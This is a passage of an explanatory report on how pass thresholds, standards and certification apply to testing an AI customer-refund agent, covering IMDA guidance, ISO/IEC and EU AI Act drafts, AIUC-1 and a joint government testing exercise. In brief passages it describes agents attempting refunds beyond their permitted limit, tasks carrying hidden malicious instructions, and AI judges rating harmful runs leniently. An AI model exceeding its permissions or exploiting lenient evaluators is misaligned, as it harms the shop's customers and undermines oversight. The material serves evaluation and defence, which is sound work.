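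Moonshot also gives grades from A to E. A grade is easier to read than a list of scores but too coarse for the shop. Agents that get 98% and 99.5% of refunds right could easily receive the same letter, although the first would make 150 more mistakes a month. The shop would have to look up the range of scores behind each letter and decide which is good enough.

### Changing the threshold after the test

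IMDA wants organisations to set thresholds before testing but lets them adjust the thresholds afterwards. They may tighten a threshold if the harm turns out to be worse than expected, or relax it if, for example, they have added a safeguard later in the process. They must base any change on evidence and document it.

Lowering a threshold can make a large difference to which agents pass. An agent with a true success rate of 96% makes twice as many mistakes as the shop meant to allow when it set a pass mark of 98%. On the shop's test of 200 requests, this agent has about a 10% chance of passing. If the shop is willing to settle for 97% when the score falls just short, the chance rises to 31%. The team may honestly believe its reasons for lowering the threshold each time, but it will look for such reasons only when an agent has failed.

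There is still a good case for letting a shop change its threshold. The threshold is meant to limit harm to the shop and its customers, and a safeguard can reduce that harm without improving the agent. If staff check every refund above $100, the agent's mistakes on those refunds matter less. A shop that could never change its threshold would get no credit for adding this check, so it might choose an easier threshold from the start.

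The shop can keep this benefit by fixing the limit on harm and changing only the limit on the agent. Its limit on harm is 0.5% wrong refunds. Suppose the agent proposes wrong refunds on 1.2% of requests, and the shop adds a check that catches 40 out of 60 wrong proposals in a test. Wrong refunds would then get through on 0.4% of requests, which meets the limit and gives the shop a plausible reason to accept the agent. But with only 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share the check catches runs from about 54% to 77%. The rate of wrong refunds could therefore be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.55%, so the shop doesn't have enough evidence yet to accept the agent.

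Adding a safeguard is therefore a weak justification for changing a threshold until someone has tested the agent and the safeguard together. Documenting the change lets a later reader compare the old and new thresholds and judge the reasons. The record is most useful if the shop sends it to someone outside the team that wants to launch the agent, and if the shop's contract requires the supplier to disclose every change. If the agent fails a hard gate, the shop should keep the threshold at zero, fix the failure and test again with new cases.

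### What IMDA says is missing

IMDA acknowledges gaps in version 1.0. It still needs new methods for testing agents and for testing applications that handle images and sound as well as text. IMDA also wants results and thresholds to become comparable across applications, which could eventually allow whole applications to be ranked. Developers lack benchmarks that fit particular cultures, sectors and laws, especially in healthcare and finance.

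The gap on agents matters most for the shop. An agent could write an accurate, polite and unbiased email, leak nothing and resist every attack, but pay the refund twice. Even if the shop classified this as inaccuracy, version 1.0's tests for inaccuracy would miss it because they examine the text, which is correct. Someone would have to check the payment system to find the second refund.

Two suppliers can both truthfully report that their agents "met the baseline" when one set its threshold at 95% and the other at 99.5%. Publishing the thresholds would help only a little, because the suppliers may also have used different requests and evaluators. Comparing their results therefore requires shared tests for a particular job, which are the context-specific benchmarks that IMDA says are missing.

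For refunds, such a benchmark would need more than a shop's usual requests, because a decision that is correct under one country's law on returns may be unlawful in another. A trade association could write a common set of cases for one country and let each shop add its own policy. Until someone does, the shop's 200 past requests are probably a better test than any public benchmark.

### The starter kit for agents

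IMDA's October kit is meant to fill the gap on agents. This account of it relies on press reports of the launch. AsiaOne describes four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the logs, then keep monitoring and testing the agent after release. Much of this also appears in version 1.0, but analysing the logs is new, and it matters because an agent can reach the right result by improper means.

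Chee gives the fullest account of what the kit checks. The middle column below applies each item to the refund agent, and the last column illustrates a kind of threshold that could fit the item. These thresholds don't come from the kit.

| What the kit checks | At the shop | A threshold that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses | Looks up the order before it pays | A minimum share of runs |
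| The information it accesses | Opens only the orders it needs | A strict maximum for opening other customers' orders |
| The decisions it makes along the way | Applies the gift-card rule correctly | At most 0.5% wrong refunds |
| Erroneous or unauthorised actions | Pays twice, or pays a stranger | A limit for each class of severity, with a hard gate for strangers |
| Respect for permissions and boundaries | Asks staff before refunding more than $100 | A maximum rate of attempts, even if the payment tool blocks them |
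| Whether safeguards work | The email check stops a message to the wrong address | No misses on deliberately wrong messages, plus a review of the code |

In the permissions row, the shop should count blocked attempts. If the agent tries to pay $150 by itself and the payment tool refuses, the customer still gets the right treatment and the database looks fine. But the attempt shows that the agent doesn't reliably respect its limit, and a shop that ignored it would learn about the problem only when the block failed.

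The press reports mention no number, metric or rule for setting an agent's threshold, but they are short summaries and may have left out such details. Chee describes the kit as an extension of version 1.0, so the earlier guidance on hard gates and comparative thresholds is a sensible starting point for an agent too. The shop would have to adapt that guidance, because a threshold for a conversation doesn't cover what the agent does with its tools.

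IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. These companies know how agents fail in practice, and the kit includes real case studies. They also benefit from tests their products can pass. Neither Chee nor AsiaOne mentions any group that represents customers. Leaving out such groups would matter more for a limit on wrongful refusals, where a company and its customers want different things, than for guidance on how to read a log. IMDA plans to update the kit as it receives feedback, so it could still consult them.

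Singapore has also led a joint exercise with other governments to test agents. AISI reports that Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Korea translated test data into their own languages. One lesson was to make tasks and tools realistic, both to avoid tool errors and to make a model less likely to recognise the test. Another was that testers had to decide which parts of a tool to translate. A shop with customers in three languages faces the same choice. When it translates customers' messages for a test, it should leave the order records in English only if its real system keeps them in English. Otherwise the agent may fail on a mixture of languages it would never meet in use, or pass a test that is easier than the job.

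Singapore continued working on standards for agents after the October launch. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that on 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards that could support wider use of agents.

### Accreditation for testers

A business that doesn't want to apply the kits itself can hire a testing company, but may struggle to tell a good one from a bad one. The AI Tester Accreditation Programme addresses this. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the programme on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation named the first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

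The programme accredits testers but doesn't accredit or certify agents. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation is no guarantee that an AI system is completely safe or free from all risk. If a supplier advertises an agent as "tested by an accredited firm", the shop learns that the tester is accredited but not whether the agent passed.

To be accredited, a firm must show it can perform the specific testing services it claims to offer. The foundation also checks the firm's track record, finances, capacity and business activity in Singapore. The foundation charges no fees, so it doesn't depend on income from the firms it assesses. Accreditation lasts one year, after which a firm must apply again.

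The foundation has other close ties to the firms. Resaro is one of its premier members, and IMDA thanks Resaro, AIDX Tech and Vulcan for contributing to version 1.0, one of the guidelines the foundation checks applicants against. In a field this young, the people who know enough to write the guidelines often also sell the tests, so these ties are no sign of favouritism, but they are a reason for the foundation to publish how it reaches its decisions and how many applicants it turns down. In May, The Edge Singapore named seven firms that had expressed an interest. All five firms in the October list were among them, but outsiders can't tell whether the other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, failed, applied later or never applied.

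A firm's specific competencies matter a great deal for testing agents. Before the launch, both the foundation and The Edge Singapore said the programme would use the guidelines for LLM applications. A firm skilled at making chatbots reveal secrets may never have built a working copy of a payment system or searched a thousand trajectories for improper steps. The shop should therefore ask what each firm's accreditation covers, and whether it includes tests of tools and actions. The foundation can change its criteria when firms renew, so it could add the October kit then.

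Some of an agent's most serious risks may also fall outside the test. AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that an assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time. It excludes newly emerging risks, differences between the tested system and the one in use, problems connecting to third-party systems, and later changes. The refund agent depends on an outside payment company, and the agent's supplier may update the model at any time. If the shop wants the firm to test the connection to the payment system or return after each update, it has to put that in the contract. It also has to give the firm a threshold, because the shop decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

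## Formal standards for testing AI, published and in draft

A supplier would find a threshold from a formal standard harder to dispute than the shop's own figure, but as of December 2026, no international, European or American standard has a publicly known pass mark for agents. Some standards may still help the shop with other parts of its test. For each one, the shop needs to know whether it covers agents, gives a test method and states a number.

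### ISO and IEC

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. By July 2026, the committee had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. SC 42's main work on testing is the 42119 series.

Part 2 of the series, an overview, came out in November 2025. ISO describes it as requirements and guidance for applying an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. Testers choose techniques based on a system's risks. Boundary value analysis, a common software testing technique, tries values on either side of a limit. For the refund agent, these would be returns on day 30 and day 31, and refunds of $100 and $101. The technique suits ordinary code because programmers often make mistakes at the limits of a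 rule. A language model may handle both sides of the limit correctly and then waive it for a customer who tells a sad story, so the shop would need other techniques as well.

Part 2 is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. It costs 159 Swiss francs, and the free summary mentions neither agents nor a pass mark. The general guidance applies to agents because they are AI systems.

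Part 3 is a final draft. ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2* (2026) describes it as guidance on checking AI systems through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Formal methods prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The shop could use them on the few lines of code that compare an email's recipient with the order, but not on the model's judgement of a damaged parcel. The draft also covers how AI components interact with ordinary software, which is where a refund agent can do most of its harm.

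Part 7, on red teaming, is at a much earlier stage. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from the German standards body, gives April 2025 as the start date and still lists the part as an approved work item, meaning the committee has agreed to write it. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from the Serbian standards body, the guidance will cover how to identify risks and how to plan and run an assessment, and it will be technology-agnostic, so it should apply to agents. The shop would benefit most from a rule on how long testers must try before they can report that an attack failed.

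Singapore proposed part 8. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies attended the April meeting that considered it. ISO has since approved the project, and a working group has prepared a draft. Part 8 is limited to systems that turn text prompts into text, so it would cover the refund agent's emails but not its payments. Singapore's first starter kit has the same gap. According to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, from the British standards body BSI, part 8 will build on part 7 and on ISO/IEC 23282, which deals with evaluating language processing. Both were unfinished when Luxembourg compiled its list.

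ISO/IEC 25059, which often comes up in discussions of AI quality, is a quality model, meaning an organised list of characteristics that a good AI system should have. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* explains that users can compare their own requirements with the list to find anything they have left out. For example, the 2023 edition includes intervenability, meaning whether a person can step in before the system does harm. A shop that had thought only about correct refunds might then add a test of whether staff can stop the agent halfway through a payment. The standard helps users choose which properties to test, but it isn't itself a test. ISO was revising it in 2026.

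ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for the management system an organisation uses to set objectives for its use of AI, assess risks, check results and correct problems. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, it applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, so the shop and its supplier could both hold certificates. Each sets its own objectives, so a certificate is evidence that the company set a threshold and checks it, but not that the threshold is strict.

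### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act could make a testing standard far more important, because it imposes a legal duty that someone has to make testable. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. It gives no figure for any of these, but requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74* adds that the instructions for use should declare the expected level of performance, so the company that provides the system has to supply the number.

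Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the refund agent. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring, but not refunds. The agent could become high-risk if the shop also let it decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments. Either way, a simpler duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design such agents so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains.

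The Act doesn't define "AI agent". ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the European Commission's view that the Act still fully covers agents, because they typically combine a general-purpose model with an interface and so count as AI systems. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* describes its thinking on agents as preliminary because the technology is changing fast.

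Article 15's terms fit agents less well than the definition does. An agent that screens job applications, a high-risk use, might read each CV, look up the applicant's work history and send an invitation or a rejection. If the provider declares 95% accuracy, that could be the share of correct decisions, or the share of runs in which the agent decided correctly and opened no unnecessary files. "Consistently" could mean that the error rate stays the same from month to month, or that the agent makes the same decision when it sees the same CV twice, and an agent could easily meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

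In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to close this sort of gap between the Act's legal terms and those of machine-learning research. They intend their analysis to help the people writing the standards and benchmarks.

"Appropriate" also needs a definition. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate mitigation, and discusses the "as low as reasonably practicable" approach from safety regulation. Under that approach, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose the provider of the screening agent could cut wrongful rejections from 3% to 2% of 10,000 applicants by paying €20,000 for extra human review, or €200 for each applicant spared. If a regulator considers this a reasonable price, 3% isn't an appropriate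 level for this agent, although it might be for one whose errors cost more to prevent. The approach can produce a separate threshold for each system, but only after someone has decided how much a wrongful rejection matters.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, introduces a list of codes that assessment bodies must use when they apply for permission to assess high-risk systems. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most agents run on general-purpose models, so they seem to belong under the first code, even though agentic AI is listed under the second. An assessment body that wants to test agents would be wise to apply for both.

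### Postponed rules and unfinished drafts

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. One reason they gave was that the standards were late.

The Commission had proposed that the duty start only after it had confirmed that the standards were available. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Providers therefore know when the duty starts, but they may have to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy before any standard explains how to show that they have.

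Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppliers often replace the model underlying an agent, and if a new model counts as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption within months. A supplier could keep the exemption by staying with an old model, which may be less safe.

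Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to write the technical standards that, as the JRC explained in 2024, would define how to meet the AI Act's requirements in practice. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, but both deadlines were missed.

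One of the requested standards, EN 18286, has been published. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication on 24 July, although European Parliament Research dates it to October. The standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and, like ISO/IEC 42001, concerns how a company runs itself. The other requested standards were still in development in October.

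Of the unfinished standards, these are the most useful for testing agents:

- **Risk management.** CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went out for public comment, called an enquiry, in May 2026.
- **Logging.** CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, went out in the same month. Good logs would give testers the trajectories they need.
- **Cybersecurity.** prEN 18282 has been at enquiry since 7 May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its planned publication date. The summary promises objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its goal against a given vulnerability. No other European draft comes as close to a rule for passing or failing.
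- **Accuracy and robustness.** These are now two separate drafts, prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5.

The last two bear most directly on Article 15 and are among the least advanced. DIN opened its German projects for accuracy and robustness on 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk rules were originally supposed to apply. The committee had earlier planned to cover the subject in part 2 of the same series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", though part 2 now covers transparency, so a provider who orders it by title will get the wrong document. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new accuracy draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A draft this broad is unlikely to contain an error rate for hiring, let alone one for refunds.

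From August 2026, the committee has 16 months to finish both before the first high-risk rules apply. That is possible, but several steps remain. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European Commission will check each requested standard before its enquiry. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard again and decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Until the standard is listed, authorities do not presume that a provider who follows it complies with the law.

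CEN and CENELEC (2025) have shortened the process by agreeing to skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next edition. If a consumer group had used the enquiry to ask for a maximum error rate, the first edition will come out without one, even if everyone agrees with the group.

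No European standards are in preparation for the general-purpose models inside most agents. By October 2026 the European Commission hadn't requested any. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

### The United States

The American work is more specific to agents but at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, started the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the aim is for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to act securely for their users and work together smoothly. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST will help industry develop standards, encourage open protocols, and fund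 or carry out research on agent security and identity.

NIST began with a request for information on securing agents, with comments due on 9 March, and a paper on agents' identity, with comments due on 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Identity matters to the shop because its payment system must distinguish requests from the shop's own agent, a customer's agent and an impostor. But verifying an agent's identity doesn't show that it applies the refund policy correctly.

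NIST's guidance on evaluating benchmarks, including the statistical models of Keller and colleagues, is further along. It helps testers estimate the uncertainty of a score but does not set a required score.

The US government also tests some models before their release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before developers release them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

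In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework. If the government has a pass mark, developers can't prepare for it, and outsiders can't judge whether officials apply it equally to every company. Even if the framework were published, it wouldn't replace the shop's own test, because it covers models and not the finished product with its tools and permissions.

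### What each document offers

The table summarises the position in late 2026. For documents that must be bought or are still in draft, the last column is based on the public summary, so the full text may contain a figure that the summary omits.

| Document | Status | Does it cover agents? | Does it give a test method? | Does it state a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of testing | Published November 2025 | Yes, as AI systems | Yes, in general terms | None in the summary |
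| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Final draft | Yes, as AI systems | Guidance on several methods | None in the summary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | Approved project | Yes, any technology | Planned | None in the summary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, generative AI | Working draft | Only the text they produce | Planned | None in the summary |
| ISO/IEC 25059, quality models | Published 2023, under revision | Yes, as AI systems | No, a list of qualities | None in the summary |
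| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | Published 2023 | Yes, through the organisation | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only high-risk ones | No, left to standards and benchmarks | No, the provider declares its own level |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published 2026 | Yes, through the provider | No | None in the summary |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Enquiry | Yes, as AI systems | Criteria for judging safeguards | None in the summary |
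| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5, accuracy and robustness | Early drafts | Yes, as AI systems | Requirements and guidance planned | None in the summary of part 4 |
| NIST's agent initiative | Research and consultation | Yes | Not yet | No |
| US pre-release framework | Details not public | Advanced models only | Not public | Not public |

### Why standards bodies leave out the number

Most of these documents apply to every kind of AI system, so they can't set one acceptable error rate. A 2% error rate would be excellent for film recommendations but dreadful for doses of medicine. That problem doesn't arise for a standard that covers one particular job, such as refunds or CV screening, but nobody has written one with a numerical threshold.

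Voting rules also make it difficult to set numerical limits in a standard. An ISO standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative, so if 35 national bodies vote, nine can block it. Suppose 26 would accept a limit of 1% wrong decisions, four consider it too lax and five consider it too strict. The nine opponents would defeat the draft. All 35 could accept "the organisation shall set and justify a limit", so that wording is likely to pass.

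Whoever sets a limit decides how much risk other people bear, so it matters who takes part in setting it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the work on the EU's AI standards more transparent.

Committees also work slowly compared with how fast the models improve. The EU's first standard came 38 months after its request. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, as METR's researchers found for the years since 2019, it grows about 40-fold in that time. A demanding pass mark set at the time of the request would then be trivial when the standard was published.

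That is a good argument against thresholds based on what current models can do, but a much weaker one against thresholds based on harm. A wrongly refused $40 refund costs the customer $40 whichever model made the decision, so a limit on wrongful refusals wouldn't go out of date when models improved. The test cases might become outdated, because agents would take on harder requests and attackers would find new tricks. A committee could keep the limit in the standard and let another body update the test cases.

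### The case for a number

A test procedure can show that an agent makes wrong decisions on 3% of requests, with an interval from 2.5% to 3.6%, but not whether that rate is acceptable. Two suppliers can follow the same standard fully, both measure 3%, and reach opposite verdicts because one set its limit at 2% and the other at 5%.

The problem is more serious when a standard has legal force. Suppose the accuracy standard requires providers to choose a metric, justify a limit and test against it. The provider of the screening agent chooses a limit of 10% wrongful rejections, writes a plausible justification and passes. If the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must start by presuming that the agent complies. A rejected applicant would then have to argue against a limit the provider chose itself.

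Supporters of procedures can reply that a number without a method is worse than a method without a number. If a law demanded 98% accuracy and left the test to the provider, the provider could pick easy cases. The method therefore has to come first, which justifies delaying the number until testers agree on how to measure, but not leaving it out for good.

### Standards that do contain numbers

Some standards in other fields set a fixed pass mark rather than levels like the safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems. One is ISO 15197, which covers the blood glucose meters that people with diabetes use at home. Its 2013 edition requires at least 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. At least 99% of readings must also fall within zones of a chart where an error would have little or no effect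 on treatment. The first limit controls ordinary inaccuracy and the second controls dangerous mistakes, much as the shop has one limit for wrong refunds and a stricter one for disclosures.

The committee could agree on these figures because every meter does the same job, a laboratory can supply the right answer, and doctors know what happens when a reading is wrong. Refund agents meet the first condition only partly, since policies and laws differ, but a panel of experienced staff can supply right answers for one country's rules. A slow committee can still be useful. ISO took ten years to tighten the 2003 edition, which allowed errors of up to 20% at higher glucose levels, but buyers had a common minimum in the meantime. Regulators can ask for more, and the US Food and Drug Administration recommends stricter limits for meters sold directly to the public.

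EN 149, the European standard for respirator masks, defines classes by how much of a test aerosol gets through the filter, at most 6% for FFP2 and 1% for FFP3. The employer decides which class a job needs. A standard for agents could likewise define classes by the rate of wrong decisions on a shared set of cases, say at most 1% for one class and 0.1% for another.

ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting goods by sampling, lets the buyer choose the acceptable quality limit and provides tables for the sample size and the number of defects allowed. For a batch of 10,000 items and a limit of 0.4%, the tables for normal inspection give a sample of 200 and allow up to two defects. If the shop applied this plan to a month of refunds, an agent that failed on 0.4% of requests would pass about 95% of the time, and one that failed on 2% would still pass about 24% of the time. The tables are better at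 protecting good suppliers than at catching bad ones in a single batch, because they are designed for a long series of batches, with stricter inspection after repeated rejections.

The idea behind those tables would work for agents, though the shop shouldn't copy the tables themselves. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% takes the same number of clean tests whether the agent issues refunds or screens CVs. So a general standard could set the sample sizes, the decision rule and the way to count repeated runs without deciding how much harm people should tolerate. The limits could come from standards for particular jobs, where the people who bear the harm have a better chance of being heard.

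## What certification requires and what agent testing still lacks

Even if a standard set a limit for refund agents, the shop would still need a reason to believe a supplier's claim to meet it. For kettles and fire doors, that reason is usually a certificate from a body that follows international certification rules. Companies now sell certificates for AI agents too, but nobody can yet test an agent the way those rules expect a laboratory to test a kettle.

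### The rules for certifiers and laboratories

ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and a certifier that does its own testing has to meet the relevant parts of it.

To get a kettle certified, a manufacturer identifies the exact model, and the certifier assesses that model against written requirements, such as a maximum handle temperature. The testing laboratory needs a method that suits the purpose. If the laboratory devised the method itself, it must first validate it, for example by comparing its results with those of another method or laboratory.

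The laboratory also has to work out how uncertain its measurement is. If the limit is 60°C and the handle measures 59°C, give or take 2°C, the true temperature could be on either side of the limit. A laboratory that declares a pass or fail therefore has to document its decision rule and consider how likely the rule is to accept a bad kettle or reject a good one.

The people who evaluated the kettle must not make the final decision on the certificate. The certifier must not design or sell the kettle, or help the manufacturer design it, because it would then be judging its own work. If the manufacturer puts the certifier's mark on its kettles, the certifier must keep checking them. The manufacturer must report changes that could affect the result, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

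All this works because kettles of one model are nearly identical and stay that way, so testing a few samples can support a certificate for a million kettles.

A management-system certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company runs itself, so a supplier whose agent gets 5% of refunds wrong could still hold one. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, bars them from allowing their mark on a product because buyers could take it as a claim about the product.

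### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched in 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance gave input. In August 2026, Lovable, whose agent writes software mostly for people without technical training, became the first coding-agent platform to get the certificate. Fin, a certified supplier of customer-service agents, recommends it in *AIUC-1 Certification* for agents that read customer data and follow business policies, as the shop's agent does.

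AIUC updates the requirements every quarter, so their number varies. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary of the January 2026 version, lists 49, and Stan counted 51 in August. Fifteen of the 49 concern accountability, such as having a plan for a data breach. Many of the others require safeguards, such as keeping one customer's data from reaching another.

Only six of the 49 requirements mandate testing by outsiders. These tests cover attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, other risks the company has identified, invented facts, and tool calls. The summary gives a minimum frequency of once every three months for all of them except the tests for attacks. Stan describes every requirement as backed by quarterly outside red teaming, which is more than LatticeFlow lists.

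*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the supplier close them and tests the agent. The auditor then examines the evidence. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited as an auditor, this evidence includes production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

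AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The supplier would show that the agent can use only approved tools, that the tools limit the number or value of transactions, and that it keeps records of tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job. These controls and tests are close to what the shop needs for its hard gate.

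AIUC wants the report on such a test to record the acceptance criteria, but lets the organisation using the agent decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the public descriptions, whether in AIUC's submission, the auditors' accounts or the LatticeFlow summary, gives a pass mark. LatticeFlow's catalogue has a place for concrete pass/fail tests, but it is still empty for AIUC-1. AIUC may well have limits in its own test documents, but a buyer can't tell from the public ones whether an agent that fails 15 times in 3,000 attacks would get the certificate.

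### Insurance and independence

The certificate's most unusual feature is its link to insurance. Stan reports that customers of a certified agent are insured through the Lloyd's of London market against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. Stan considers this more concrete than a voluntary code of conduct because someone loses money if the controls fail. The insurance also gives customers someone to claim from while the law on who is liable for an agent's actions is still unsettled.

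AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings and often got inflated ones before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents.

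The founders' reply is partly convincing, but an insurer can profit from a high-risk agent as long as the price matches the risk. If an agent causes $20,000 of claims a year and its cover costs $30,000, the insurer keeps $10,000. It would keep the same amount if the agent caused $200,000 of claims and the cover cost $210,000. The incentive also depends on how AIUC and the underwriters at Lloyd's split each loss. It is weakest for harms that rarely lead to a claim, such as wrongful refusals.

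AIUC doesn't have to follow ISO/IEC 17065 to sell a certificate, but the standard is a useful comparison. It allows a certifier to own its scheme and do its own testing, so neither is a fault in AIUC-1. But a certifier that helps a client build the product will later be testing its own work. For example, it may point out that a payment tool has no refund limit, but it shouldn't help design the limit. Schellman describes AIUC's team working with the supplier to develop missing pieces, including technical ones, before AIUC tests the agent.

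The auditors are more independent, since Schellman doesn't advise the suppliers it audits. But the supplier chooses its auditor, and Zeltser warns that auditors who compete for repeat business may promise a fast and easy audit, as has happened with SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing service companies. BSI advertises three accreditations with its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A hurried buyer could miss that these are for certifying management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, while accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC.

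Opinions on the content are more favourable. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, praises the scheme because outsiders can test many of its safeguards, and says the rule on separating customers' data fills a gap in SOC 2. arc42 includes the scheme in its catalogue of software quality standards because the topic matters, but its entry, *AIUC-1*, cautions that the scheme is one small company's commercial initiative.

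UL, an older testing company that has long certified electrical products, offers a rival certification. It published requirements for AI in products in October 2025 and began selling certification days later. AI CERTS's *UL 3115* describes a three-year certificate with annual surveillance. Annual checks are reasonable for a machine that rarely changes, but the shop's agent would handle 120,000 requests in a year, possibly on several different models.

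### The joint test by government institutes

Laboratories show that their results are comparable by testing the same item. Under ISO/IEC 17025, they are expected to do this wherever such comparisons are available and appropriate. The nearest equivalent for agents is the joint exercise run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies formed in November 2024. Several governments translated test data for the exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published in January, presents the results.

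The first part, led by Singapore, tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained a hidden malicious instruction, and some were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as sending data to a person who shares a name with someone else. Human annotators from the institutes and two other models judged the trajectories.

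The larger agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between languages are unreliable. The judges' results are more important for certification. One judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%. Both tended to be more lenient than the annotators. In one case, a judge's output described the agent starting a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

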